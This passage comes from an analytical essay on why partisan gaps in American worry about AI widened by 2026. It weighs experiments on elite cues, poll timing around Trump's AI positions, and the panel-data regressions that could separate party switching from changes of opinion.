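To isolate the influence of leaders, researchers would need to describe the same AI policy to everyone and mention a leader's support to only half. They could then fit:

support = *a* + *b*₁ × Republican + *b*₂ × named + *b*₃ × (Republican × named) + error

"Republican" is 1 for Republicans and 0 for Democrats, and "named" is 1 if the description says Trump supports the policy. *b*₃ is the change in Republicans' support when his name is added, minus the change in Democrats' support. Suppose 60% of each party supports a policy without his name, and adding it raises Republican support to 68% and lowers Democratic support to 45%. Then *b*₃ is 8 − (−15) = 23 points, and a party gap has appeared even though the policy is the same.

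*How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (Mitts and Raviv, 2024) came close to this design. The American experiment randomly varied both the message about AI and its source, but the published abstract gives no results. The experiments with published results test something slightly different.

Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, named a party as the culprit of deceptive AI use rather than as a sponsor. In June 2024 they recruited 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents. One group read about Democratic candidates using AI deceptively, another read about Republican candidates doing so, and a control group read nothing. Participants then said whether governments should immediately stop the development and use of powerful AI systems.

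In the control group, 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats supported a halt. Reading about deception significantly increased Democrats' support, whichever party was to blame. If Democrats had been thinking mainly in partisan terms, they should have reacted much more strongly to deception by Republicans than by their own side, so the result suggests that they were responding to the misuse itself. The experiment doesn't show whether leaders can change opinions by endorsing an AI policy, because it tested reactions to politicians' misuse of AI, not to their policy positions.

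Toscano and Stone's election experiment did attach parties to policies. Its Democratic and Republican candidates each supported one of three: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state regulation of AI, or speeding up permits for power plants that serve data centres.

Trump and Harris voters both favoured candidates from their own party who supported liability. Republicans nationally were roughly neutral about candidates who wanted to limit state regulation, even though Trump shared that position. The party label therefore did not make his position popular with them. However, the experiment measured support for the candidate, not the policy, and the description did not mention Trump. His endorsement might have had a larger effect than the party label of an unnamed local candidate.

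Battiston and colleagues tested speeches by an unnamed politician with no party and found that the speeches' effects did not differ by ideology. This would happen if people divide over AI only when they know which side the speaker is on, but also if party cues had no effect. Repeating the experiment with named politicians would distinguish these explanations.

### Does the timing fit?

The wider gaps of 2026 appeared under a Republican administration that promotes AI. This would be expected if a lack of signals had kept earlier gaps small, though the details fit that explanation less well.

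Support for developing AI changed first. Jones surveyed 11 new people every day and found that Republicans' average support overtook Democrats' in December 2024, a month after Trump won the election. He had not yet taken office, so voters could not have been reacting to his administration's policies. Jones suggests that people may support powerful technologies more when their own party is about to control the government. He also mentions AI's growing association with Elon Musk, which may have worried Democrats, and its commercialisation, which may have appealed to Republicans. The exact month of the change is uncertain because the survey had only about 330 respondents a month.

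Partisan differences in worry appeared later. Republicans and Democrats were equally worried in Pew's June 2025 survey and in the University of Wisconsin-Madison survey that October, but 21 points apart in Quinnipiac's poll the following March. By January 2026, after Republican leaders had twice failed to pass a measure blocking state regulation, Trump had signed an executive order calling for national rules that placed a minimal burden on AI companies. The timing of the gap therefore fits Trump's clearer position on AI policy better than the change of president alone, although these polls used different questions and samples.

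Axios suggests that Trump's embrace of AI may have reassured some Republicans. That could help explain why concern among Republicans fell between 2023 and 2025, but not why, in the following year, Pew found that concern barely changed among Republicans and rose among Democrats. Voters can also react against the other party's leader, so Trump's support for AI may have alarmed Democrats more than it reassured Republicans.

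Age can account for very little of the party gap, although Axios also points out that young voters lean left and fear for entry-level jobs. In Quinnipiac's March poll, no two generations differed by more than 8 points. Even if the share of young adults were 20 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, age would produce a party gap of only 1.6 points (0.20 × 8).

A more serious rival explanation is that people's associations with AI have changed. Jones found that the odds of a respondent mentioning water or electricity when explaining their view of AI rose about 6.5-fold each year. If people increasingly associate AI with data centres and their environmental harms, Democrats might become more worried without any cue from Trump. This would be a version of the "many uses" explanation, in which the public's main example of AI has changed.

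Having the other party in power could even make AI more attractive. *Ad Machina* starts from the idea that people may see AI as less partisan than politicians. By that reasoning, Democrats under Trump might prefer to have an algorithm make some government decisions, even while they worried more about AI in general.

Cancellation is the weakest explanation for the change. People's caution and faith in markets don't change much in a few months, so one of these traits would need to have become much more or less closely connected with worry about AI. That is possible, but something would have had to cause it, and political leaders are an obvious candidate.

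### What panel data would have to show

A modest amount of party switching can open a wide gap between the parties in worry about AI, even if the total number of worried people stays the same. For example, a group might have 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans, with 50 worried people in each party. If 10 worried Republicans become Democrats and 10 calm Democrats become Republicans, 60 Democrats and 40 Republicans will be worried, a gap of 20 percentage points.

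Saunders, in *AIPolitics 19*, describes how voters with consistent opinions on other issues moved to the party that matched them once its leaders had made the choice clear. Such switching is less likely to explain much of the 2026 gap, because few people would change party over an issue that ranks 29th. Still, some may have switched for other reasons that are also associated with worry about AI, such as distrust of big business.

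Panel data could separate party switching from changes of mind. Researchers would need to ask the same people about their party and their worry before and after the gap opened, and then fit two equations:

worry in 2026 = *a*₁ + *b*₁ × worry in 2024 + *c*₁ × party in 2024 + error

party in 2026 = *a*₂ + *b*₂ × party in 2024 + *c*₂ × worry in 2024 + error

If *c*₁ is large, people from different parties who were equally worried in 2024 had diverged by 2026. If *c*₂ is large, worry predicted who would change party. Both coefficients could be large.

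A large *c*₁ would still not prove that voters followed or reacted against their leaders, because Democrats and Republicans also read different news and live in different places. Better evidence would be a divergence that began soon after Trump announced a position and was widest among people who knew what it was. If people who had never heard his views diverged just as much, his influence would be a poor explanation. Researchers would also need to ask about data centres, jobs and trust in AI companies in each survey, to see whether opinions on these changed before general worry did.

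Some of the necessary data may already exist. Pew Research Center (2025) uses a standing panel, so researchers could compare the answers of any members who were asked the same AI question in different years. The Russell Sage Foundation is funding a project by Magistro that will survey 2,000 Americans in each of four waves over 18 months and examine whether beliefs about AI's economic effects shift differently by party. The project would have to survey the same people each time to distinguish people who changed their minds from people who changed parties. Magistro announced the grant in June 2026, when much of the gap had already opened.
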